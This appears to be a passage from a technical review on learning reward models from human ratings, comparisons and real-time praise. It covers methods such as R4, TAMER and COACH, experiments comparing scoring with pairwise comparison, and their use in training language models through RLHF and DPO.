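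In a separate analysis of noisy ratings, Kharyal and colleagues show that the expected loss is lowest when each trajectory's rank equals the average rating it would receive. Occasional mistakes therefore do little harm if better trajectories still get higher ratings on average. The analysis does not account for the program drawing trajectories at random, and it does not help with consistent errors, such as the person in a hurry putting route B in the top class every time.

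### Six simulated tasks and eight people

The fairest test of the new loss changed only the loss, using fixed sets of trajectories rated by a program. On HalfCheetah, agents trained on R4's reward reached an average return of 3,638, compared with 1,746 for the older rating method. On Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target, the averages were −20 and −39. On a task that involved balancing a double pendulum, the final results were similar, but R4's agents learned faster. Kharyal and colleagues then moved a share of the pendulum trajectories into a neighbouring class. R4 did about as well with 80 percent of the trajectories moved as the older method did with 10 percent.

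They also tested R4 on six control tasks in which the agent received feedback as it learned. The other methods were White and colleagues' and three that learn from comparisons, called PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. The table gives the average final return over five runs:

| Task | R4 | Older rating method | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 293 |
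| Cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 had no significant advantage over the older rating method on the two Quadruped tasks. Kharyal and colleagues report that it had significantly higher final returns than every other method on the other four tasks, and learned significantly faster on three. The claim about learning speed is doubtful, because the p-values they list for it meet their significance threshold against all four methods only on Humanoid-stand. They set that threshold at p < 0.0125 to allow for four comparisons per task.

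Each method had the same feedback budget, with one rating counted as one comparison. This seems to favor the comparison methods, because a comparison shows two segments and a person would have had to watch twice as much video. But a rating contained much more information. The simulated rater began with as many as 17 classes on some tasks and sorted every segment without error, whereas each comparison had only two possible outcomes. People might not be able to make such fine distinctions. R4 also had its own schedule for requesting feedback and its own way of choosing segments, although the other methods did no better when they used its schedule.

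Eight people took part in a further study, seven on Reacher and six on Hopper, the one-legged robot. They could choose their own number of classes, and used between 4 and 12. They could also add a class below the lowest if they saw something worse, and skip clips they were unsure about. Kharyal and colleagues collected 100 ratings from each person for each task and trained a separate reward model on each set, so they did not have to reconcile different people's scales.

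With these ratings, R4's agents averaged −28 on Reacher and 1,410 on Hopper, compared with −45 and 724 for the older method. Both differences were significant. Participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, so the method can tolerate ratings that do not follow the benchmark's reward exactly. Some classes contained only one clip. R4 has to use that clip in every calculation, so a mistake in its rating would have a large effect.

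Other features of the study made the task easier than it might be elsewhere. Six of the eight participants worked in artificial intelligence or machine learning. The instructions ranked typical behaviours, from falling over at once to hopping several times in a row. Hopper clips ended when the robot fell, so a reward model could get much of the order right by giving the same positive reward for every step.

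### Why praise is not a reward

People can also judge behaviour as it happens, for example by pressing one button for good and another for bad. A designer might use these signals directly as rewards. Suppose a dog has to follow a path round a flower bed to a house six steps away. Its owner gives +0.5 for every step onto the path or into the house, and −0.5 for every step onto flowers.

- Walking to the house earns 6 × 0.5 = 3, and the walk is then over.
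- The dog can also take three steps along the path, two through the flowers and one back onto the path where it started. This loop earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the dog can repeat it forever.

With a discount factor of 0.99, endless looping has a return of 17.0 and going to the house has a return of 2.9. The owner would have to praise the last step about 30 times as strongly as the others for going to the house to have the higher return. Although each of the owner's responses was sensible, a dog that maximises their sum will keep looping and trampling the flowers.

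Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* that people do give feedback like this. They asked 39 people to respond to single moves by virtual dogs, on a scale from −1 for a mild shock to +1 for treats. A six-step loop through the garden earned +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave it a positive total. The participants understood what dogs want, since 92 percent said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praisings to nothing.

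Among people whose responses fell into a clear pattern, about half praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The other half praised any move that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could collect praise by walking back and forth. Only one person gave feedback that would have worked as a reward. Ho and colleagues conclude that people mostly use praise to tell the learner that an action was right, and expect the learner to interpret it that way.

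### TAMER: predicting the praise

TAMER, a method from Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), already treated feedback this way. It trains a model to predict the signal the person would give for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Where the dog could turn into the flowers, the model predicts +0.5 for staying on the path and −0.5 for turning, so the dog stays on the path and reaches the house.

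The agent does not add up future praise, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contrasts this with a later variant, VI-TAMER, which sets the factor close to 1 and seeks the most total praise. Seeking the largest total brings back the danger of loops.

TAMER relies on the person to look ahead. Someone who judges the first step of route B, unlike someone who scores the finished walk, has to know where the step leads and whether another would have been better. The rater needs similar knowledge to a demonstrator but does not have to carry out the action, which can be an advantage. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent trained with a neural-network version of TAMER did better at the task than the people who had trained it.

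Timing also makes it hard to tell which action a signal refers to. Knox and Stone assume that nobody can react in less than 0.2 seconds, but in one of their tests, with a hill-climbing car, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. They therefore spread each signal over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. The model does not change when the person gives no signal, because the person may have stopped paying attention.

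Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared 66 lines on average. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought their agent could not improve. However, the best methods at the time cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after several thousand games.

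### COACH: praise for improvement

Knox and Stone suspected that people raise their standards as the agent improves, but they had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, using another virtual dog. Participants watched the dog walk to a goal three times and gave feedback on each step on a scale from −50 to 50. On the first two walks, depending on the group, the dog went straight through forbidden squares, took a detour that avoided them, or took the best route. On the third walk, the dog took the detour in every group.

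The first step of the third walk was identical for everyone. People who had seen the dog do worse gave it +9.8 on average, those who had seen the same detour before gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the dog do better gave it −10.8. A model that predicts one fixed signal for each action cannot fit all three averages.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback expresses the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the agent usually does:

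advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. V(s) is the average of these values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. In the park, treat the choice of route as a single action, with the returns −8, −9 and −12 as its values. The advantages then depend on the robot's habit:

| The robot usually takes | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
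|---|---|---|---|
| C | +4 | +3 | 0 |
| B | +1 | 0 | −3 |
| A | 0 | −1 | −4 |

The human praises the robot for taking route B while it still tramples two flower beds, gives no feedback once B is its habit, and scolds it for taking B once it has learned to take A. MacGlashan and colleagues give the same argument for any three actions, and point out that animal trainers deliberately give feedback this way. Trainers praise an imperfect action as long as it is an improvement, and need less and less praise as the animal learns.

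Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback f to change the policy directly, without a reward model. If π(s, a) is the probability of the action and θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, the change is

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where α sets the size of the step and ∇π is the direction that makes the action more probable. Dividing by π prevents common actions from having more influence just because they occur more often. Praise makes the action more likely, scolding makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If f equals the advantage, the policy on average moves towards a higher expected return, until no small change can improve it.

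People fit this model only roughly. The dog that repeated its detour was doing what it usually did, so its advantage was zero, but people scolded it at least as severely as the dog that had got worse. In a second experiment by Ho and colleagues, people trained one dog over several days. Their praise for correct steps declined, as the advantage would, but it was still positive when the dog no longer made mistakes. The model also requires the rater to know the agent's habits, which the rater can only estimate by watching.

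Fading praise can make TAMER unlearn good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it a single reward, and it drove forward. The reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so the predicted reward for staying fell below the one for driving.

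The robot learned all five behaviours the researchers tried with COACH, each in under two minutes, and three of them with TAMER. The trainer was one of the researchers and used the kind of feedback that COACH expects, so the result does not show how well COACH works with other people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw pixels in Minecraft.

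MacGlashan and colleagues tested Q-learning, TAMER and COACH in a simulated grid with three kinds of feedback. When the feedback was the true task reward, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises total reward, did best. When the program praised each correct action, Q-learning fell into loops, and TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When the feedback was the advantage, COACH did best, and TAMER failed to improve in 29 percent of runs, even after 100 attempts at the task.

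## Whether people compare more reliably than they score

People's feedback on a virtual dog's step depended on how the dog had behaved before, and someone who scores robots may change standards in a similar way. After an hour of watching robots fall over, a rater may give a high score to one that merely stands. This is one reason why many researchers prefer comparisons. Their argument has three premises:

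1. People are more consistent when they compare two things than when they score each one.
2. Comparisons do not require a scale that all raters share, or that one rater applies in the same way all day.
3. These gains outweigh the information lost. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, while a score from 0 to 100 could provide more than six.

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and varied less when making them. One explanation is that a scorer has to keep the scale in working memory, where it can shift. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could compare consistently much more easily than they could score consistently, especially on the robot tasks, but they reported no measurements of this.

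### Seven tasks for online workers

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured whether people compare more reliably than they score. They set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and recruited 100 people for each. They randomly assigned each person to score or compare. In one task, the scorers estimated the distance in miles between two American cities, for 16 pairs of cities. The comparers saw two of these pairs at a time and chose the pair that was farther apart.

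To count errors the same way for both groups, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons. Giving one question a higher number than the next counted as choosing the first, and a tie counted as half an error. Five of the tasks had known answers. For the other two, rating advertising taglines and the relevance of search results, the "error" is how often people disagreed with each other.

In this first version of the results, comparers made fewer errors on every task. The largest difference was on distances, where the error rates were 17 percent for comparing and 46 percent for scoring, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published revised figures, in which the 46 percent became 20. The times are medians for the whole task:

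| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Numbers of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
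| Search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing still does better on six tasks in the revised figures, but the advantage is large only for circles and piano notes. Only about 50 people did each version of a task, so the differences of two to four points on the other tasks could easily be due to chance.

The tagline task is probably the most like judging a robot, because people had to weigh originality, clarity and relevance against each other. Comparing was no more reliable than scoring in that task, although some of the disagreement may have been a matter of taste. People may well compare more reliably when they judge one simple quantity, such as size or pitch, but these experiments give little reason to expect the same when they have to weigh path steps against flowers.

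Comparers finished sooner than scorers on all seven tasks, but they saw the same questions in pairs. If each question appeared in only one pair, the comparers gave half as many answers and took longer per answer on five of the seven tasks. For distances, a comparison would then have taken 10.5 seconds and a score 9 seconds.

### Comparisons that nobody calculated from scores

Sorting scores gives comparisons, but the comparisons aren't enough to recover the scores. The data processing inequality is a theorem that no calculation on a set of data can increase the information it contains about something else. This seems to imply that comparisons can never be better than scores.

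But the theorem covers only comparisons that someone calculates from the scores. A person who compares directly gives a new answer, and may reach it in a different way. Shah and colleagues suggest this explains their results, because people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting.

In the park, a person comparing routes A and B only has to weigh four path steps against one flower step, while a scorer has to assess each route in full. Suppose each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 2.8, and B scores higher than A 36 percent of the time. If a direct comparison has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the person wrongly prefers B 16 percent of the time.

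The theorem does apply to a designer who already has scores. Liu and colleagues' method, for example, converts scores into comparisons, which cannot add information about the trajectories. The conversion can still help if the learning algorithm would otherwise handle the scores incorrectly, for instance by treating a rater's extra 20 points as reward. Designers who train language models on numerical ratings also have to choose between using the ratings directly and converting them into comparisons.

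### Whether comparisons avoid the need for a scale

Suppose a rater scores the park routes on the scale that starts at 20, but becomes three points more generous during the session. Route A gets 12 early on and route B gets 14 later. B would have got 11 early on, so the scores put the routes in the wrong order. If the rater sees both routes together, the same generosity applies to both and doesn't affect the comparison. Comparisons therefore remove the effect of a rater's general leniency, even if it changes slowly.

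They do not remove differences in what raters want, such as the hurried person's preference for B.

Designers can also keep using scores and correct some problems with scales by fitting a separate intercept, separate class boundaries or a separate reward model for each rater. These corrections work if a rater is always strict or always lenient, but not if the rater's scoring changes during the session. White and colleagues warn that attention and fatigue may cause such changes.

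*Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* (Wang and Shah, 2020) shows that even badly calibrated scores can be worth keeping. The paper allows any distortion of the scores, including one chosen by an adversary, as long as the scores remain consistent with the ranking. It proves that some methods using these scores always do better than every method using only the ranking.

An example shows how this is possible. Two raters each watch one route, and chance decides who gets A and who gets B. Neither can rank anything, because each sees only one route. The lenient rater adds 20 points to the return and the strict one adds 10:

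| Lenient rater sees | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | A, correctly | 11 |
| B | 2 | 11 | B, wrongly | 9 |

The better item, A, gets the higher score only half the time, but the gap between the scores is wider when it does. A learner that is more likely to pick the higher-scored item when the gap is wide will therefore choose A slightly more than half the time, even without information about which rater is lenient.

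This weakens the argument that scores are useless without a shared scale. Direct comparisons may still contain fewer errors than a ranking based on scores. A rater whose standards drift can also score B above A, which violates the theorem's condition.

### How much less noise is enough

Comparisons could be more accurate than scores and still be a bad choice, because each one contains little information. Shah and colleagues analysed this trade-off for d items, each with an unknown true value. In their model, a score is the true value plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σc. A person who compares two items judges the difference between their values with an error of standard deviation σ, and reports only which item seems better. This model of comparisons is the Thurstone model, which is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model.

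Suppose that a designer can afford n answers and spreads them evenly over the items or pairs. The minimax risk is the expected error of the best possible estimation method on the true values that are hardest for it. For scores, the average squared error per item is

σc² × d/n

For comparisons, it lies between two limits:

b₁ × σ² × d/n and b₂ × σ² × d/n

The numbers b₁ and b₂ depend on σ and on the range of the true values, but not on d or n. Comparisons are better if σc²/σ² is greater than b₂, and scores are better if that ratio is less than b₁. The choice therefore depends on how noisy the two kinds of answer are. Collecting more answers reduces both errors at the same rate, so it does not change which is better.

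The two limits are too far apart to show whether comparisons or scores are better in most real cases. With the constants Shah and colleagues gave in 2014, comparisons are certain to be better only if σc is at least nine times σ, and often the ratio has to be much larger.

A rough calculation gives a more useful threshold. If there are many items and their values are close together compared with the noise, the average squared error from comparisons is about

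(π/4) × σ² × d/n

Comparisons are then better if σ is less than about 1.13σc. The threshold can be above σc because each comparison provides information about two items.

This also limits what the error rates from Mechanical Turk can show. A comparison calculated from two scores contains the errors of both, so its noise is √2σc, or about 1.41σc. Fewer errors in direct comparisons therefore imply only that σ is less than 1.41σc, as Shah and colleagues point out in the 2016 journal version of their paper. If σ were 1.3σc, people would make fewer errors when comparing directly, but by the rough calculation their scores would still give better estimates.

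Shah and colleagues also estimated true values from the workers' answers on three tasks. They repeatedly drew five scorers and five comparers at random and fitted the matching model to each group's answers. On spelling mistakes, the average squared errors were almost equal, at 0.350 for scoring and 0.358 for comparing. Comparing gave a lower error on piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and a much lower one on distances (0.168 against 0.330). It also gave a more accurate ranking on all three tasks.

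The result for distances is doubtful. The ranking from the scores had a correlation of only 0.085 with the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If scorers put 80 percent of pairs in the right order, as the revised table implies, the correlation should be roughly 0.6. A correlation of 0.085 fits the original error rate of 46 percent, and the estimates are the same as in the 2014 version. Whatever made that error rate too high may also have affected this result.

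Comparisons also require the designer to choose the pairs well. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, nobody can tell how A and B rank against C and D. Comparing items in a chain (A with B, B with C, C with D) connects them all, but errors add up along the chain. On three Mechanical Turk tasks, Shah and colleagues got the worst estimates from a chain and the best from spreading the comparisons over all pairs. This is less of a problem for a reward model that uses shared features, since any pair with different numbers of flower steps can provide information about w2.

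### Exact scores from a program

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested scores and comparisons on the same tasks. In one version of their method, a program gave the reward model the exact return of each segment, which the model learned to predict by minimising squared error. In the usual version, the program only indicated which of two segments had the higher return. On the simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better. In the Atari games, the two versions often performed very differently, but neither was consistently better.

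This is surprising because the comparisons contained less information than the exact returns. The program made no mistakes in either version, so human inconsistency cannot be the reason. Christiano and colleagues think the regression was difficult because the size of the rewards varied so much.

Suppose the park robot wanders along the path for 1,000 steps early in training. If the reward model predicts a return of −990 instead of −1,000, the squared error is 100. If it swaps the returns of routes A and B, predicting −9 and −8 instead of −8 and −9, the two squared errors add up to only 2. The regression therefore mainly reduces the error on the long walk, although the difference between A and B matters more for choosing a route. With comparisons, the long walk has almost no influence on training once the model predicts that it is much worse than the other routes.

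In the Atari games, the researchers had limited the rewards so that the model effectively had to predict only whether each was positive, negative or zero, not how large it was. This may be why comparisons had no consistent advantage there. They considered this approach unsuitable for the robots, because the relative sizes of those rewards matter for learning.

The experiment is therefore evidence about fitting a neural network to returns by least squares. It is a good reason to use comparisons, or at least to avoid plain regression, but it does not show that people compare more reliably than they score. R4's good results with ratings from an error-free program have the same limitation.

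### Rating and comparing film clips

White and colleagues had 20 participants each train one simulated robot twice, once by rating clips of one to two seconds and once by comparing pairs of them. Seven people worked with Cheetah, seven with Swimmer and six with Hopper, which had to learn a backflip. Participants first watched examples of good and bad behaviour, then had 30 minutes for each method, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between.

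Participants in White and colleagues' study averaged 14.03 ratings a minute (4.3 seconds each) but only 8.7 comparisons (6.9 seconds each). On the Cheetah task, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, which the researchers attribute mainly to pairs of clips that looked very similar.

Much of the apparent conflict with the Mechanical Turk experiments, where comparers finished sooner, disappears when time is measured per item in both studies. A comparison covers two clips, so White and colleagues' participants spent 3.4 seconds per clip when comparing and 4.3 when rating. Comparing was faster per item, as on Mechanical Turk, but slower per answer.

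The tasks also differed in ways that would affect the times. Participants in the robot study chose between only two ratings, in effect good or bad, while scorers on Mechanical Turk had to come up with a number, such as a distance in miles. Clips also take time to watch, so showing two instead of one adds a delay, whereas showing a second circle on a page adds hardly any.

In the questionnaires, participants described comparing as more demanding and more discouraging than rating. They also felt they had done the task more successfully with ratings. But they liked the two methods equally, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

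The robots that learned from ratings did about as well as those that learned from comparisons, or better. On Cheetah, one participant's ratings led to a final reward below −10, while most of the other runs ended above 20. When White and colleagues looked only at the three participants with the best results, ratings did clearly better than comparisons. But choosing participants by their results is risky, especially from a group of seven. One of the researchers also did better with ratings than with comparisons, in a single run of each. For the backflip, the researchers judged the best videos themselves and preferred the one from ratings.

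This study shows that ratings can be quick and pleasant to give, at least with two classes. It did not measure how often people would give the same clip the same rating again, so it does not show that ratings are more consistent than comparisons. A two-class rating also provides at most one bit of information, like a choice between two clips, so the study provides little evidence about finer scales. White and colleagues suggest using ratings early on to find roughly good behaviour and comparisons later to refine it.

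### If both kinds of judgement are equally biased

The advantage of comparisons over scores may depend on what researchers assume about the people making the judgements. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines this in a simple setting where the agent takes one action and immediately receives a reward. It must learn its policy from a fixed set of human judgements.

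They assume that people's ratings are distorted but, on average, still in the right order. In their main example, an action with reward r gets an average rating of r², where r is between 0 and 1. Rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 then become average ratings of 0.04 and 0.01. The better action still has the higher average rating, but the gap has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.03, so random errors hide it more easily.

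Ji and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the reward lost by learning from these ratings shrinks no faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of ratings. Halving the loss can therefore take 16 times as many ratings. If comparisons follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, halving the bound on the loss takes only four times as many comparisons. But this model assumes that people compare the true rewards, while the ratings are based on distorted rewards.

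When Ji and colleagues gave the comparers the same distortion, the advantage disappeared. They considered a choice between two actions whose distorted rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the random error in a rating has standard deviation σ, the numbers of answers needed to find the better action satisfy

ratings needed / comparisons needed < 0.25σ²

At σ = 1, ratings need less than a quarter as many answers as comparisons. They need fewer for any σ up to 2, where the error is twice the range of rewards.

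The theorem is not entirely even-handed, because it fixes how reliable comparisons are. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, people choose the better option with probability 0.731 when the difference is 1, as for routes A and B. Since 1 is the largest possible difference here, they choose wrongly at least 27 percent of the time, however obvious the answer is. If people compared more reliably, fewer answers would be needed and the formula would no longer hold.

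Because comparisons work well in practice, Ji and colleagues infer that people are probably less biased and less uncertain when they compare than when they score. This is plausible, but success in training agents is weak evidence for it, because comparisons can also succeed by making the reward model easier to fit, as the 2017 experiment with exact scores shows.

### What to measure first

Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a small sample of both comparisons and scores on items whose true values are known, and measuring the noise in each before choosing between them. For a robot, these items could be clips from a similar task that already has a trusted reward function.

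For scores, σc is the spread of the errors that remain after correcting for the rater's scale. For comparisons, the designer can work out σ from the share of wrong answers. If people get 16 percent of comparisons wrong when the true difference is 1, as in the example with routes A and B, σ is about 1. If σc is 2, then σ is below the rough threshold of 1.13σc, which is 2.26, so comparisons would give better estimates from the same number of answers.

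The designer also needs to time the answers, since raters' pay usually depends on time. At the speeds White and colleagues measured, people give about 1.6 ratings in the time one comparison takes, so comparisons are the better use of that time only if σ is below about 0.89σc. This threshold is only a guide, because their participants rated with two classes, whereas the calculation assumes numerical scores.

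For a new task such as a backflip, there may be no true values to check against. The designer can still show raters some clips both early and late in a session, and repeat some pairs with the left and right clips swapped. If scores for the same clips rise or fall, the rater's scale is drifting. If swapping the clips changes the answers, the rater is guessing or favours one side. These checks measure consistency but not correctness, so the person in a hurry, who prefers route B every time, would pass them all.

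## Comparisons and ratings in training language models

People can judge text just as they judge clips of a robot. A language model writes responses to a prompt, such as a question, and a rater compares two of them or scores one. Developers call training on such judgements reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its standard form closely follows the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues.

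### From segments to whole responses

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. The language model is then the policy, since it gives every possible response a probability. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single number. Developers often build it by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs this number. They fit the numbers to the raters' comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model.

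In the park example, adding a constant to the reward for every step could change the best route. Adding a constant does less harm when training a language model. Suppose the reward model adds 20 to the score of every response to one prompt. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the probability of each comparison result stays the same. The best response also stays the same, and the language model cannot choose its own prompts to collect the extra 20. But because of such constants, a developer cannot conclude that a response with a score of 15 is better than a response to a different prompt with a score of 5.

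In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to increase

expected reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence measures how far the probabilities of the responses have moved, and τ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards responses that the reward model scores too highly.

Ziegler and colleagues built a reward model from a language model in this way in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that the InstructGPT team had people rank several responses and used every pair as a comparison, so a ranking of four responses gave six comparisons. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization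 (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO treats the increase in a response's log probability, relative to the starting model, as its reward.

### What developers collect now

Comparisons are still the standard feedback, according to the 2026 survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, but raters now often say how much better one response is. Developers disagree about how to use these graded answers. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four levels of preference. Meta then treated the top two levels as the same in training and discarded comparisons rated at the other two.

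Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three ways to keep more of the information. One subtracts a margin from the predicted difference in reward, so the reward model has to predict a larger gap to get the same loss. Another multiplies the loss by a weight, as if the rater had given a strong answer several times. The third uses a soft label, which treats "better" as if 85 percent of raters had preferred that response. A soft label of p fits best when the difference in reward is log(p/(1 − p)):

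| Answer | Margin | Soft label | Best-fitting difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these numbers by intuition. Their method instead learns the boundaries between the levels from the data. It resembles the methods for rating classes, but it divides up the difference between two rewards rather than the return of one segment. On new pairs, it predicted the rater's answer to within one level about 85 percent of the time.

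Other developers combine comparisons with ratings of single responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) supplements comparisons with quality labels for each response to give the scores a fixed meaning, and reports improvements of 2.9 to 7.4 percent on four benchmarks. A developer who wants to discard all poor responses needs such a score for each one. When only the ranking matters, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends models that compare responses.

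The rater may also be another language model, and some tasks need no rater. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) attributes the greatest advances in reasoning to tasks where a program can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Human judgement is still necessary for tasks like planning a trip, where there are many degrees of success.

### Rating and comparing the same responses

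Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested ratings against comparisons on the same responses. Raters saw a prompt with two responses. They rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses but could not call a tie. The researchers kept about 7,000 pairs and trained reward models that all started from the same language model. They tested these on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each have a better and a worse response:

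| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons calculated from the ratings | 92.9% |

Models trained on ratings and models trained on comparisons did about equally well when the comparisons recorded how strongly people preferred one response. Training on both worked slightly better, but only when people made the comparisons themselves. Adding comparisons calculated from the ratings didn't help, as the data processing inequality would suggest. These differences are small, and the saved version of each model to report was chosen by its RewardBench score, so luck may explain some of them.

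Wang and colleagues also found that raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, and concluded that comparisons make finer distinctions than ratings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they kept only the three most similar answers out of up to five. If five raters each tossed a coin to decide which response was slightly better, at least three would always choose the same one.

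Overall, the two kinds of judgement matched closely in this study, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness. But the raters could see both responses when they rated each one. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had collected ratings and comparisons separately, and found that they disagreed for 58 percent of 500 pairs. GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons disagreed for 59.4 percent of about 42,000 pairs. Both figures include pairs where a rater gave the two responses the same score but preferred one in the comparison. People also disagreed with each other, so the choice of format cannot explain all of the 58 percent. A fourth person's comparisons matched the verdict of three others only 62.7 percent of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie.

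Bansal and colleagues then used reward models to pick the best of several responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the results instead, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. A benchmark made of comparisons may therefore favour models trained on comparisons.

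Liu, Pan and colleagues tested how finely raters should grade their comparisons. They assume that the labels are right on average. For example, if 80 percent of people prefer the first response, raters with three options might say "better" 60 percent of the time and "same" 40 percent of the time, which averages 0.8 if "better" counts as 1 and "same" as 0.5. The researchers suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of people would prefer that response.

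They simulated the labels with an existing reward model, which supplied the share of people who would prefer each response. The table shows the accuracy of reward models trained on these labels and tested on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
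| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the benefit came from adding a third level. On new pairs from the training dataset, accuracy was 93 to 94 percent for all the labels. The simulated labels were right on average, so the simulation does not show whether people could estimate what 75 percent of others would prefer. It also did not test ratings of single responses.

Language models used as raters may do worse with comparisons than with scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four models compare responses and score them from 1 to 7. When the losing response was rewritten to sound more confident, long-winded or flattering, it won about 35 percent of the comparisons but got the higher score only 9 percent of the time. In another test, both responses followed every formatting instruction, so neither should have won. The models gave equal scores to 85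 to 93 percent of these pairs, but called a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of the comparisons.

These results favour scores when style might mislead the rater. However, a rater that gives almost every response a 6 will also rarely change its verdict, and the experiment with rewritten responses did not measure whether the verdicts were correct. The four models are also much weaker than current ones.

### When to subtract one score from another

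Some developers have numerical scores for every response and still train on pairs. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies when this helps. It compares two ways of fitting a reward model to the same scores by least squares. Value regression predicts each score, and value difference regression predicts the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Unlike a plain comparison, the difference shows how much higher one response scored than the other.

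Lee and colleagues assume that

score = value of the response + shift for the prompt + random error

The shift can be any number, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt. Suppose each useful fact in a response is worth one point, and raters are generous on an easy prompt and harsh on a hard one:

| Prompt | Facts | Score | Prediction of value regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 8 | 8.88 |
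| Easy | 2 | 9 | 7.53 |
| Hard | 5 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Hard | 6 | 3 | 2.12 |

Value regression estimates that each extra fact lowers the score by 1.35 points, because the responses to the hard prompt have more facts and lower scores. It therefore picks the worse response to both prompts. Value difference regression uses only the differences between responses to the same prompt. One extra fact adds one point on each prompt, so it estimates the correct value of 1. Subtracting the scores removes the effect of prompt difficulty, just as a separate intercept for each rater removes the effect of how strict or lenient that rater is.

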